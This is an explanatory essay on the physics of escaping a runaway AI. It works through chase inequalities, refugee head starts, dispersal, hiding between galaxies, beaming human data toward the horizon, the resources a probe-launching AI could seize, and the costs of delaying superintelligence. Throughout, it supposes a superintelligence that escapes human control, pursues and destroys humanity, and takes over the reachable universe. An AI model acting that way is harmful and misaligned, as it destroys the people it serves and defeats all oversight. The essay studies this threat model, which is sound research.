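Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX partly to put a colony on Mars, as insurance against disasters on Earth. In 2012 he explained the plan to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis replied that it would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy humanity there too, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history of the AI industry that draws on interviews with more than 80 people.

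Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, gives a milder version, in which Hassabis only told Musk to add AI to his list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind. The best-known wording, "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", comes from the investor Peter Thiel, who retold the story in an interview that UnHerd (2025) reported. The substance of the exchange is therefore fairly well supported, but the exact words are second-hand.

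Light takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a probe at 1% of the speed of light would take at most about a day and a half. Musk has since decided to build a "self-growing city" on the Moon first, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. The Moon is little more than a light-second away. Either colony might survive a disaster that stayed on Earth, but an AI that builds spacecraft could reach both.

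Fleeing to another star, or even to the Andromeda galaxy, would only delay an AI's arrival, because both are in the Local Group, which expansion will never pull apart. A pursuer travelling at 1% of the speed of light would reach Andromeda in about 250 million years, and the smallest stars there will shine for trillions of years. Only a very slow AI would be confined to the Milky Way, since by Ord's figures a probe needs about 0.2% of the speed of light to escape it.

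Refugees who want permanent safety therefore have to leave the Local Group and keep going. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider how powerful groups in space might pursue weaker ones. They conclude that competing groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand to claim as many resources as possible.

### The chase

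Suppose refugees leave Earth at a fraction f of the speed of light and keep re-accelerating, so that the expansion of space doesn't slow them down. The AI launches pursuers at a speed g, which is at least as fast, after a head start of H. In conformal time, both groups cover comoving distance at a constant rate. When the refugees have been travelling for a conformal time τ, they are fτ from Earth and the pursuers are g(τ − H) from Earth. The pursuers catch up when these distances are equal:

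$$f\tau=g(\tau-H),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau=\frac{gH}{g-f}$$

In a universe that didn't expand, the faster side would always win. In ours, only D = 16.5 billion conformal years remain. If τ is D or more, the pursuers never catch up, however long they keep trying. The refugees therefore escape if

$$H\ \ge\ D\left(1-\frac{f}{g}\right)$$

Against a pursuer at the speed of light, g is 1 and the head start has to be D(1 − f). Refugees at 99% of c need a head start of about 165 million years. At 99.9% they need about 16.5 million, and at 99.99999% about 1,650. Probes can't reach the speed of light, so refugees would need a slightly shorter head start against them. The AI's signals do travel at that speed, but refugees could refuse to run anything they received.

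To have a head start of 165 million years, the refugees must leave 165 million years before the AI launches its pursuers. Fleeing at 99% of c therefore wouldn't protect them from an AI that escapes in the next few years and soon sends pursuers. It could only be a precaution against an AI that escapes in the distant future or waits a very long time before sending them.

If both sides have the same top speed, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and any head start is enough, as long as the refugees never stop. But each year of head start makes up for a speed advantage of only about one part in 16.5 billion, so an AI that spent a century improving its engines before setting out could still catch them.

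It would probably have more energy to put into them as well. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that when two groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources wins unless the other surprises it, because it can send the same probes to the same destinations faster. But a group that starts with less can still win by collecting resources on the way. In one example, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The first has 80% of a solar system's resources, travels at 83% of c and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of c and would take 361 years by the direct route. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their matter to launch faster ships, it arrives after 214 years. An AI that had taken over the solar system could use the same method to overtake refugees who had left with a few shiploads of supplies.

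A speed limit that applies to everyone might save the refugees. If dust and radiation destroy anything that goes much faster than, say, 99% of the speed of light, the AI can't use its extra energy to go faster than that. Sandberg notes that neither side has an advantage once both are at such a limit. The refugees would still have to reach the limit with human engineering, before a superintelligence had worked on the problem.

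### Stopping somewhere

People who never stop would have to live on their ships forever. Suppose instead that they settle in a galaxy at comoving distance x. Pursuers would get there at conformal time H + x/g. The settlement is permanently safe if that time is D or later, so x must be at least g(D − H). The refugees also have to arrive before conformal time runs out at D, so x must be less than fD. The safe galaxies lie in a shell between these two distances.

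If both sides travel at the same speed v, the refugees arrive at conformal time x/v, when D − x/v remains. The safety condition becomes

$$H\ \ge\ D-\frac{x}{v}$$

The right-hand side is the horizon radius at the moment of arrival. Refugees can safely stop once the horizon radius, in light-years, is no larger than their head start in years. The era of isolation begins when the universe is 150 billion years old. The horizon radius will then be 6.3 million light-years, so people who settle at that time need a head start of at least 6.3 million years.

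With a shorter head start, the refugees have to travel for longer. If they leave 100 years ahead, they cannot safely stop until the universe is about 340 billion years old, when the horizon's comoving radius falls to 100 light-years. In the far future the horizon stays at an ordinary distance of 17.3 billion light-years, so its comoving radius is 17.3 billion light-years divided by the scale factor. It reaches 100 light-years when cosmic distances are about 173 million times their present size. Distances will be about 2,750 times their present size when the universe is 150 billion years old, and will then need about 16 more doublings, each taking 12 billion years.

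The table assumes that both sides travel at close to the speed of light:

| Head start | Age of the universe at the earliest safe stop | Galaxies where refugees could settle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 340 billion years | 300 |
| 10,000 years | 260 billion years | 31,000 |
| 1 million years | 180 billion years | 3.1 million |
| 6.3 million years | 150 billion years | 19 million |
| 100 million years | 100 billion years | 310 million |
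| 1 billion years | 62 billion years | 2.9 billion |

The galaxy counts come from the volume of the shell. With a head start of 100 years, the shell is 100 light-years thick, and each light-year of thickness at that distance holds about three galaxies, which slip out of reach during the 100 years before the pursuers leave. Whole galaxies, though about a thousand times wider than the shell's 100 light-years, can fit inside it because space expands while gravity stops each galaxy from growing. By the time the refugees arrive, the shell will be 17.3 billion light-years thick in ordinary distance.

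Finding the right galaxy would be extremely hard. The refugees would have to know the horizon radius to within about six parts in a billion, but reasonable choices of cosmological parameters now differ by about 3%. They could keep measuring the expansion on the way, but they would need to be on course for their final destination by the time the universe is 150 billion years old. After that, a ship between groups of galaxies may have no other group within reach.

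The trip would also be very long for the people on board. Their clocks would run slow by a factor of about 7 at 99% of c and 2,200 at 99.99999%, so between now and the start of the era of isolation, about 19 billion years would pass on the slower ship and about 60 million on the faster one. Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans.

### Is a million years enough?

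Some people who favour spreading through space give much more optimistic estimates. They say refugees would be beyond Earth's horizon after a million years at an average speed of 99% of c, after 100,000 years at 99.9%, and after 1,000 years at 99.99999%.

By the inequality, however, a million-year head start is too short for refugees travelling at 99% of c if their pursuers travel at the speed of light. Light gains one light-year on them every hundred years, so it catches them after about 100 million years, 99 million light-years from Earth. That is only twice as far as the Virgo cluster and far short of the horizon. A million-year head start is enough only if the pursuers travel no faster than 99.006% of c.

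The optimistic figures are too small by a factor of about 165 at the two lower speeds and about 1.65 at the highest. They are also inconsistent with one another. Going from 99.9% to 99.99999% of c reduces the gap between the ship's speed and light speed by a factor of 10,000, so the head start should shrink by the same factor, but in these figures it shrinks by a factor of only 100.

Even the longer head starts assume that the ships keep re-accelerating. A coasting ship slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, so the gap between it and light widens throughout the journey. To escape light, its head start in conformal years has to equal the difference between light's final reach and its own, in comoving light-years. The table gives the head start for both kinds of ship:

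| Refugees' launch speed | Head start if they re-accelerate (conformal years) | Head start if they coast (conformal years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 8.25 billion | 12.2 billion |
| 99% of c | 165 million | 2.3 billion |
| 99.9% of c | 16.5 million | 760 million |
| 99.99999% of c | 1,650 | 7.7 million |

Head starts of up to a few hundred million years are nearly the same length in conformal and ordinary years, but the longest head starts are longer in ordinary years. Counting from now, 8.25 billion conformal years is about 12 billion ordinary years.

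At the highest speed, a ship that coasts needs a head start more than 4,000 times as long. It stays very close to the speed of light until cosmic distances have grown about a thousandfold, then slows down just when its escape depends on covering the last few million light-years.

Re-accelerating takes time too. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that settlers would need about 40 years to put a new star system's resources to use. If the refugees stopped for 40 years every 100 million light-years, they would make about 165 stops and lose about 3,200 conformal years in total. At 99.99999% of c, they would then need a head start of nearly 5,000 years instead of 1,650.

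It is doubtful that a ship could survive at that speed. Sandberg calculates how much a ship would be heated by flying through the thin gas between the stars. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of c. A metre-long needle with a front of one square centimetre could get to about 99.995%, but would still need a head start of about 900,000 years to escape a pursuer travelling at light speed. The gas between galaxies is far thinner, so refugees might leave the Milky Way at 99.7% of c and speed up outside. Crossing 50,000 light-years at the lower speed would delay them by less than 200 years, but they would need a second launcher outside the galaxy.

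They would also have to brake. To stop a one-tonne payload from 99.99999% of the speed of light, even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into light and sent it out of the nozzle, would need a starting mass of about 4,500 tonnes. Launching that rocket would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in two seconds. Humanity would need more than two million years to collect that much energy at 12 trillion watts, Ord's figure for its present power use.

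### Does spreading out make people safer?

People might also scatter to many places, hoping that something survives, without trying to outrun any particular AI. Sen (2015), in *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday*, worked out this strategy for vacuum decay, but his reasoning applies to any disaster that spreads no faster than light. People settle worlds in many places, and the expansion of the universe carries those worlds apart until light from one can no longer reach the others. After that, a disaster that starts near one world will usually spare the rest.

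Scattering helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are n settlements, each with the same small chance of being destroyed every year and an average lifetime of T. Since any of the n might go first, the first loss comes after T/n on average. The second comes T/(n − 1) after that, and so on, so the last survivor lasts on average for

$$T\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

Expected survival time grows very slowly with the number of settlements. Ten settlements multiply it by 2.9, and ten million multiply it by only about 17. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (2015) derives this result but predicts a smaller real gain, because settlements start out close together and one bubble of decayed vacuum could destroy several of them.

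To do better, the settlements have to keep founding new ones. Sen recommends having at least one civilization in every region the size of the horizon. Distances in space double roughly every 10 to 12 billion years, which increases the volume eightfold, so the number of civilizations would have to grow eightfold in that time too. Founding more than that adds little protection, because a bubble that destroys one civilization is likely to destroy its neighbours within the same horizon.

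The growth cannot last, because only a finite amount of matter is within reach. Starting from one civilization, settlers would run out of new galaxies after about 11 doublings of distance, around the start of the era of isolation. Even if each group of galaxies were split up until every star had its own civilization, there would be no new stars to settle after about 300 billion years. Dispersal can therefore delay extinction for a very long time, but it cannot keep reducing the risk forever.

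Sen adds that such an expensive project makes sense only if the danger is large enough. He argues that because the universe has survived for 13.8 billion years, its half-life is probably not much shorter than 10 billion years. He acknowledges that people disagree about this kind of inference, since nobody could observe a universe that had already decayed.

Settling other stars may also make people less safe. Every new settlement is another place where someone might build a runaway AI, set off vacuum decay if that is possible, or release self-copying weapons. Even if most settlements behave well for billions of years, a single one could start a disaster that spreads to all the others. This becomes more likely the more settlements there are and the longer they last.

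A simple model shows that having many settlements is dangerous while they can reach one another but protective once they cannot, so each side is right in one of these cases. Suppose there are ten million settlements, and each starts a disaster once in a trillion years on average. If every disaster destroys all of them, the expected time until the end is 100,000 years (a trillion divided by ten million), plus the time the disaster takes to spread. If each disaster destroys only the settlement that started it, the last survivor can expect to live for about 17 trillion years.

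Ord draws the same distinction between the eras of connection and isolation. War or a dangerous ideology could spread from one outpost to the others in the era of connection, but in the era of isolation a disaster could strike an outpost only if it started there. The change is gradual, because later disasters cannot spread as far. If settlers travelled at nearly the speed of light to a galaxy 10 billion light-years away and lost control of an AI as soon as they arrived, the AI could reach at most 6.5 billion light-years from that galaxy. An AI that leaves Earth today could reach up to 16.5 billion light-years.

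The case against settlement depends on how the risk at each settlement changes over time. If the risk stays constant, disaster is almost certain eventually. If it falls quickly enough as people learn to control their technology, the total chance of disaster can stay small even over unlimited time. Good defences might also protect a galaxy from self-copying weapons or a rival AI, but no defence could stop vacuum decay.

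One way to reduce the danger is to keep settlers asleep, or without dangerous technology, until cosmic expansion has separated them. Someone would have to enforce this for about 100 billion years. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, so good rules have to be in place before the settlements lose contact. Giving every settlement the same trustworthy AI to enforce the rules might work, but any flaw in that AI would then be present in every settlement.

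Dispersal is most useful against a dangerous AI on Earth if the settlers leave early and never build a similar one. If they take the same technology and unsolved problems with them, they will face the same danger where they settle.

### Sending data instead of people

Nothing can overtake a message that travels at the speed of light. In the chase inequality, f is 1 and g cannot be larger, so any head start is enough. *AI Safety without Alignment* proposes, as a last resort, transmitting human biological information, or anything else people want to protect, towards the event horizon before an AI can stop them. The AI could never catch the signal, even if it destroyed every copy on Earth.

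The amount of data need not be large. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which take up less than a gigabyte. At 100 bits a second, sending one would take about two years. To turn the genome into a person, someone at the other end would have to understand the code, build a living cell around it and find a way to raise a child, preferably with some record of human language and culture.

A message beamed into space would preserve nothing usable until someone received it. One reader, who had expected the proposal to be nonsense, came to accept the idea of beaming out detailed information about humanity and hoping "someone picks it up". But nobody knows whether anyone is out there, and at great distances a signal from any existing transmitter would be too faint to detect.

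Expansion makes signals even harder to receive near the horizon. In the last 100 light-years before it, expansion would stretch a signal by a factor of about 170 million. Visible light would arrive as radio waves nearly 100 metres long, and a message that took two years to send would take more than 300 million years to receive.

Closer receivers that are still beyond the range of the AI's probes would be better targets. If the probes travel at half the speed of light, seven-eighths of the affectable universe is out of their range. A careful civilization might still refuse to use the data, because it could not easily tell a genome sent by humans from a trap set by an AI.

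People could also send their own receivers ahead, so they wouldn't have to find someone else to pick up the signal. A ship that left early could listen for updates from Earth and store them, though the data would be only as safe as the ship.

### Hiding

Refugees who cannot outrun an AI might still avoid its notice. Sandberg suggests that the weaker side in a race may want to launch early and in secret, because the stronger side can win any race it knows about. Secrecy would be difficult for people leaving Earth, because a launch near the speed of light takes an enormous amount of energy and a very large machine, and an AI that took over Earth would probably have records of the launch. The refugees could still change course once they were out of sight.

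Hiding works much better against an AI that is looking for people than against one that is gathering matter. An AI that takes apart every galaxy it reaches would eventually find a colony hidden there, even without looking for it. The best hiding place would be somewhere with nothing worth taking, such as the space between groups of galaxies. Ord estimates that there is only one galaxy for every 1,100 cubic million light-years, so a dark ship drifting between them would be very hard to find.

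Such a ship would have to wait for the expansion of the universe to carry it out of reach. If it were 5 million light-years from the nearest group, that would happen when the universe was about 154 billion years old. Running a one-megawatt habitat until then would take about 7 million tonnes of hydrogen, less than the mass of a small asteroid, if a reactor could fuse all of it into helium. Keeping machinery and people going for 140 billion years with no outside supplies is much harder than carrying the fuel.

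### The retreat of a warned civilization

A distant civilization that saw the AI coming could flee as well, and would start with an advantage that people on Earth lack. Suppose it is at a comoving distance L and sets out directly away from Earth as soon as it sees light from the AI's launch. It leaves at conformal time L, already a distance L from Earth. If it travels at a speed f below the front's speed g, the front never catches it provided that

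$$L\ \ge\ D\,\frac{g-f}{1-f}$$

For a front at 99% of c and refugees at 98%, the limit is 8.25 billion light-years. If the refugees travel at only 90%, it rises to about 14.9 billion. If they are as fast as the front, they can stay ahead of it from any distance.

People who flee may prefer to settle somewhere instead of travelling forever. If they can hold the galaxies they reach first, they don't have to give up everything near home. Under Olson's border formulas, a civilization 3 billion light-years away that set out when it saw the launch would get about 430 million galaxies if both sides expanded at half the speed of light, and about 60 million if both expanded at 99% of it.

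If the AI can break through any border, only galaxies beyond its final radius are safe. Settlers from the same civilization could reach about 120 million of these at half the speed of light, but fewer than 200,000 at 99%. All of them lie on the side facing away from Earth, in a region at most 1.5 billion light-years deep at the lower speed and 30 million at the higher. To reach them, the settlers would have to leave almost as soon as they saw the launch and cross most of the affectable universe.

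## How much matter, energy and computation lies within reach?

A runaway AI that launched probes today and met no rivals could reach at most the 20 billion galaxies of the affectable universe. But most of the matter there may be useless to it, and how much it could compute with the rest depends partly on how cold the universe is at the time.

### Matter and starlight

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, which average half the Sun's mass. They give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light, as much as 10²⁰ Suns. Ord proposes this output as a fourth level of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they control. The first three levels are the sunlight that falls on a planet (2 × 10¹⁷ watts), the output of a star (4 × 10²⁶ watts) and the output of a galaxy (4 × 10³⁷ watts).

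For probes that keep re-accelerating, all these totals scale with the cube of the probes' speed. The starlight within reach would be 5 × 10⁴⁵ watts at half the speed of light and 4 × 10⁴³ watts at a tenth. These figures are based on the stars' current output. Even light would take about 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies, and today's Sun-like stars will have burned out by then, so an AI would never collect the whole 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts at once.

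Stars hold less than 1% of the matter. The table takes an inventory by Sandberg and colleagues and scales it to the affectable universe:

| Form of matter | Share of all matter | Mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | 85% | 3.6 × 10⁵² |
| Gas between galaxies | 14% | 6 × 10⁵¹ |
| Stars, including dead ones | 0.8% | 3.5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Gas within galaxies | 0.3% | 1.1 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Black holes | 0.02% | 1.1 × 10⁴⁹ |
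| Planets and other solid bodies | 0.001% | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

The first two rows account for about 98% of all matter by Ord's count, and an AI might not be able to use either. Dark matter hardly interacts with anything except through gravity, and nobody knows how to do anything useful with it. The gas between galaxies is ordinary matter, but there is only about one hydrogen atom's worth in every four or five cubic metres. To gather a kilogram of it, a probe would have to collect all the gas in a cube as wide as the Sun.

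The inventory also suggests that Ord's range for the number of stars is too high. At half the Sun's mass each, 10²³ stars would have more than twice the mass of all the matter in the region, including dark matter. The mass in the table gives about 3.5 × 10²⁰ stars, close to the 4 × 10²⁰ in Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an online reference article.

### More energy than starlight

Stars release only a small fraction of the energy in their mass. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts only about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy, and a star like the Sun fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it dies. Over its whole life, it turns about 0.07% of its mass into light.

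Gas falling into a black hole can release more than 80 times as much energy as the same mass would in a star. The gas forms a spinning disc, and friction heats the disc until it glows. By the time the gas reaches the last stable orbit around a non-rotating black hole, it has given off 1 − √(8/9), or 5.7%, of its mass as light. Feeding every star in the affectable universe to black holes would release about 2 × 10⁶⁶ joules, while letting them all shine would release about 2 × 10⁶⁴. An AI that arrived after a galaxy's stars had been shining for billions of years would therefore have lost very little of the available energy, if it could take the stars apart and steer their gas into black holes.

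Dark energy makes up 69% of the region's roughly 10⁷⁰ joules. Ord points out that if anyone could tap it, it would far exceed all other sources, because the amount grows as space expands. But Sandberg and colleagues think it is unusable in principle.

### Bostrom's estimates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known estimates of how many lives these resources, often called the cosmic endowment, could support. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, because other civilizations might already have settled parts of any larger region. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, so it would have a population of 10²³ if each star supported 10 billion people.

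The population would be far larger if people could live as computer simulations of human brains, called emulations. Bostrom assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, based on a published design that relies on advanced nanotechnology, and that emulating one brain would require 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ people, and 10¹³ stars could support 10³⁸ people at a time. If each person lives for 100 years, that is 10³⁸ lives a century.

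In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) extended the estimate to everything that probes could reach, which is about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at 50% of the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99%. These counts match Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy totals if each galaxy has about 50 billion stars, so they apply to probes that coast.

For biological humans, Bostrom assumed that a tenth of the stars have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives 100 years, that gives 10¹⁶ lives per planet and about 10³⁵ in total. Building habitats in space instead of settling planets would raise the total by many powers of ten.

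For emulations, the number of lives is

$$\text{lives}=\frac{N\times C\times t}{b\times L}$$

where N is the number of stars, C the operations per second that each one powers, t the time it shines, b the operations per second that one emulation needs, and L the length of a life. The table gives Bostrom's inputs and some alternatives, so that readers can substitute their own:

| Input | *Superintelligence* | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
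|---|---|---|---|
| N, stars | 2 × 10²⁰ (probes at 99% of c) | 6 × 10¹⁸ (probes at 50% of c) | divides by 33 |
| C, operations per second per star | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴² (Bostrom's 2003 figure) | divides by 100,000 |
| t, seconds of starlight | 10¹⁸ (32 billion years) | 3 × 10¹⁷ (the Sun's lifetime) | divides by 3 |
| b, operations per second per emulation | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ (Arbital's figure) | multiplies by 100 |
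| L, seconds per life | 3 × 10⁹ (100 years) | none | none |

Bostrom's inputs give a total of 2 × 10⁸⁵ operations and 3 × 10²⁷ operations per life. Dividing the total by the operations per life gives about 7 × 10⁵⁷ lives, or roughly 10⁵⁸. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter, describes 10⁸⁵ operations as a minimum. With all four alternatives, however, the formula gives about 6 × 10⁵² lives.

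The least certain input is C, for which Bostrom uses 10⁴⁷ operations a second. The Sun's whole output could power about that many at room temperature if each operation erased one bit and the computer used the minimum energy physics allows. Ordinary arithmetic erases many bits per operation, and if each operation erased a thousand, the same energy would support a thousandth as many lives.

The estimate also assumes that there are no alien civilisations. If others confined Earth's descendants to a radius of 250 million light-years, the number of lives would fall by a factor of more than 100,000. One reader of the *Superintelligence* passage objects that digital minds might not be separate individuals with human-like lives, so a count of lives is misleadingly precise. This objection matters less for a runaway AI, which could use the operations for whatever its goals required.

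### What it costs to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum cost of erasing information. A memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and erasing it leaves a 0 in both cases. The basic laws of physics never merge two different situations into one, so the difference must survive somewhere else, as extra disorder in the surroundings. Physicists measure this disorder as entropy. Adding it to surroundings at temperature T takes at least

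$$E=kT\ln 2$$

of energy per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the cost is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the microwave background today, it is about a hundredth of that.

A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping all its intermediate results, copying out the answer, and then running the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. But every machine makes some errors, and correcting them means erasing the faulty bits. A civilization with a fixed supply of energy can erase only a limited number of bits, and the limit rises as the temperature falls.

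The cosmic microwave background cools in proportion to the expansion of space. In 500 billion years, cosmic distances will be about a trillion times what they are now and the background will be at about a trillionth of its current temperature, so the same energy would erase about a trillion times as many bits.

The cooling will eventually stop, because the event horizon itself gives off faint radiation, much as the horizon of a black hole does. Its temperature is

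$$T=\frac{\hbar H}{2\pi k}$$

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and H is the universe's final growth rate. With Ord's parameters this comes to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The background will reach that temperature after about 100 more doublings of cosmic distances, or 1.2 trillion years. (Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion.)

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) points out that this radiation sets a minimum temperature. Anything left alone will settle at the horizon's temperature, and keeping it colder takes more energy than the radiation could supply. Freeman Dyson had suggested that living things could make a finite store of energy last forever by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating for longer and longer as the universe cooled. Krauss and Starkman objected that this works only if the universe never stops cooling, which the minimum temperature rules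 out.

If dark energy faded away, the horizon would disappear, and so would the minimum temperature it sets. Krauss and Starkman argue that Dyson's plan would still fail, because the alarm clock that ends each hibernation would eventually break and a finite machine can perform only a finite number of computations with finite energy. Ord thinks a version of the plan might just be possible in such a universe.

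### Is it worth sleeping until the universe is cold?

The microwave background is now about 10³⁰ times as warm as the lowest temperature the universe will reach. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would gather resources early and then do almost nothing for hundreds of billions of years or more. By their estimate, converting the Earth's mass to energy would power more computing at the lowest temperature than converting the whole observable universe would at today's temperature. They call this waiting aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it may explain why astronomers see no aliens. Such a civilization would still want to stop matter from escaping, so it might leave traces, such as bound groups of galaxies heavier than standard cosmology predicts.

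A gain of 10³⁰ is a theoretical maximum. Each erasure leaves some heat behind, and very cold objects lose heat extremely slowly. Near the floor, even a computer as wide as a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to cool down after erasing one bit. The table is based on Sandberg and colleagues' figures for a computer of that size with 2 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms of matter to use as fuel, roughly the mass of the stars in a supercluster:

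| Running temperature | Time until the fuel runs out | Bits erased | Gain over 2.7 kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ kelvin | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin | about 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

(Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ bits in the first case, but their own power and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰.)

They consider the middle row more realistic than the last. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the background will reach in roughly 300 billion years, bits flip mainly through quantum tunnelling, so further cooling does little to prevent errors. The first row applies if protons decay, which some theories predict but nobody has observed, and the computer has to finish within 10³³ years. The gain from waiting would then be a factor of hundreds of thousands, far short of 10³⁰.

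Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reasoning behind the aestivation hypothesis. They argue that Sandberg and colleagues assume a computer must dump its entropy into the microwave background, although today's universe has many other places to put it.

Suppose a civilization has a hot rock and a cold rock. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasure of bits, putting the resulting entropy into the cold rock, until the two rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more entropy the rocks can hold, not on the temperature of the sky. If the rocks are well insulated, they keep all their energy, and the civilization can still use it when the sky is colder.

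Waiting pays only once everything within reach is at the same temperature and the background is the only colder thing left. For matter at temperature T_R and a background at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits a civilization can then erase is proportional to

$$\frac{T_R}{T}-1-\ln\frac{T_R}{T}$$

With matter at 300 kelvin, this expression equals about 105 if the background is at today's 2.7 kelvin, and 30 billion if the background is at 10⁻⁸ kelvin. A civilization that ran its engine today and then let its matter cool along with the background would get the 105 and almost nothing more. At this stage, therefore, the gain from waiting is as large as Sandberg and colleagues say.

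Bennett and colleagues have the stronger argument. Most computing could still happen in the distant future, but their argument removes the reason to do nothing before then. A civilization could compute now using the temperature differences around it, keep the heat in, and still benefit later as much as if it had waited. Aestivation is therefore a weak explanation for why we see no other civilizations. Bennett and colleagues concede that their model treats the background as an unlimited place to dump heat. The real background thins out as it cools, which could undermine both sides' conclusions about the far future. Insulating matter for hundreds of billions of years might also be impossible.

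Under either account, an AI that wanted as much computation as possible would have reason to send its probes early, because more galaxies move out of reach over time, and the universe will cool whether or not the AI waits. Bennett and colleagues add that the falling temperature makes even cold, inert matter worth taking, since it can be used as insulation or to store entropy.

Distant galaxies would be much less useful to an AI that needed to combine all its results in one place. Ord counts about 2 billion galaxies that it could reach and still receive results from, but even the nearest would have to send them before the era of isolation, when the background will be only a few thousand times colder than today. An AI that saved a single galaxy's energy for 500 billion years could do about as much computing as one that used all 2 billion galaxies before isolation.

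## How do these limits change estimates of what is at stake?

A runaway AI could take up to 20 billion galaxies that humanity's descendants might otherwise have used. How much that number should matter depends on how quickly the galaxies are moving out of reach, who else would have used them, whether the horizon is real, and whether totals this large and uncertain should guide decisions at all. Calculations with round inputs can illustrate how much each question matters, but they are not forecasts.

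### Is it worth waiting to be safer?

In 2003 Bostrom pointed out that stars are already burning with nobody to use their light. He estimated that about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster. Even so, he concluded that avoiding a catastrophe matters more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay that people could realistically cause would waste only a tiny part of the total, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. Reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

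Ord's figures allow an even longer wait, since at one part in 5 billion a year the affectable universe takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of its volume. To illustrate, let p be the chance of a good outcome, and suppose that waiting raises it by Δp. The expected number of well-used galaxies is p times the number within reach, so the longest delay worth accepting is roughly

$$T=\frac{\Delta p}{p}\times 5\ \text{billion years}$$

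If p is close to 1, one percentage point is worth about 50 million years of delay. If p is 50%, the same percentage point raises the expected number of galaxies by 2% and is worth about 100 million years. If the future ran only on starlight, the 50 million years would fall to about 33 million, because a star like the Sun uses up about one part in 10 billion of its lifetime's light each year.

The delays people are debating are much shorter. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Waiting 14 years would put about 40 galaxies out of reach, but reducing the risk of disaster by three parts in a billion would make up for the loss.

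Waiting has a much larger cost than lost galaxies, however, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime, such as a war or an engineered pandemic. This illustrative table shows the longest delay that would be worth one percentage point less risk from AI, if p is close to 1:

| Yearly chance that something else destroys humanity | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 50 million years |
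| 1 in a million | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |

Even a background danger of one in a million a year matters about 5,000 times as much as the shrinking horizon. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites a model in which waiting stops being worthwhile once the yearly proportional improvement in AI safety falls to the level of this danger. The well-known figure of millions of years for a worthwhile delay therefore applies only to a civilization that is almost perfectly safe while it waits.

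### What delay costs people alive now

Bostrom's new paper considers only the interests of people alive today, none of whom can wait 50 million years. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and most of the diseases that kill them.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it still increases life expectancy as long as

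$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This is true for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for a delay during which AI becomes safer. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. The best delay is also longer for people who care less about the distant future than about the next few years, because they give less weight to centuries of extra life.

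About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Adding one percentage point to the risk that all 8 billion people die adds 80 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only existing people, and assumes that superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies during a delay, would therefore accept a delay of up to about 16 months to lower that risk by one percentage point.

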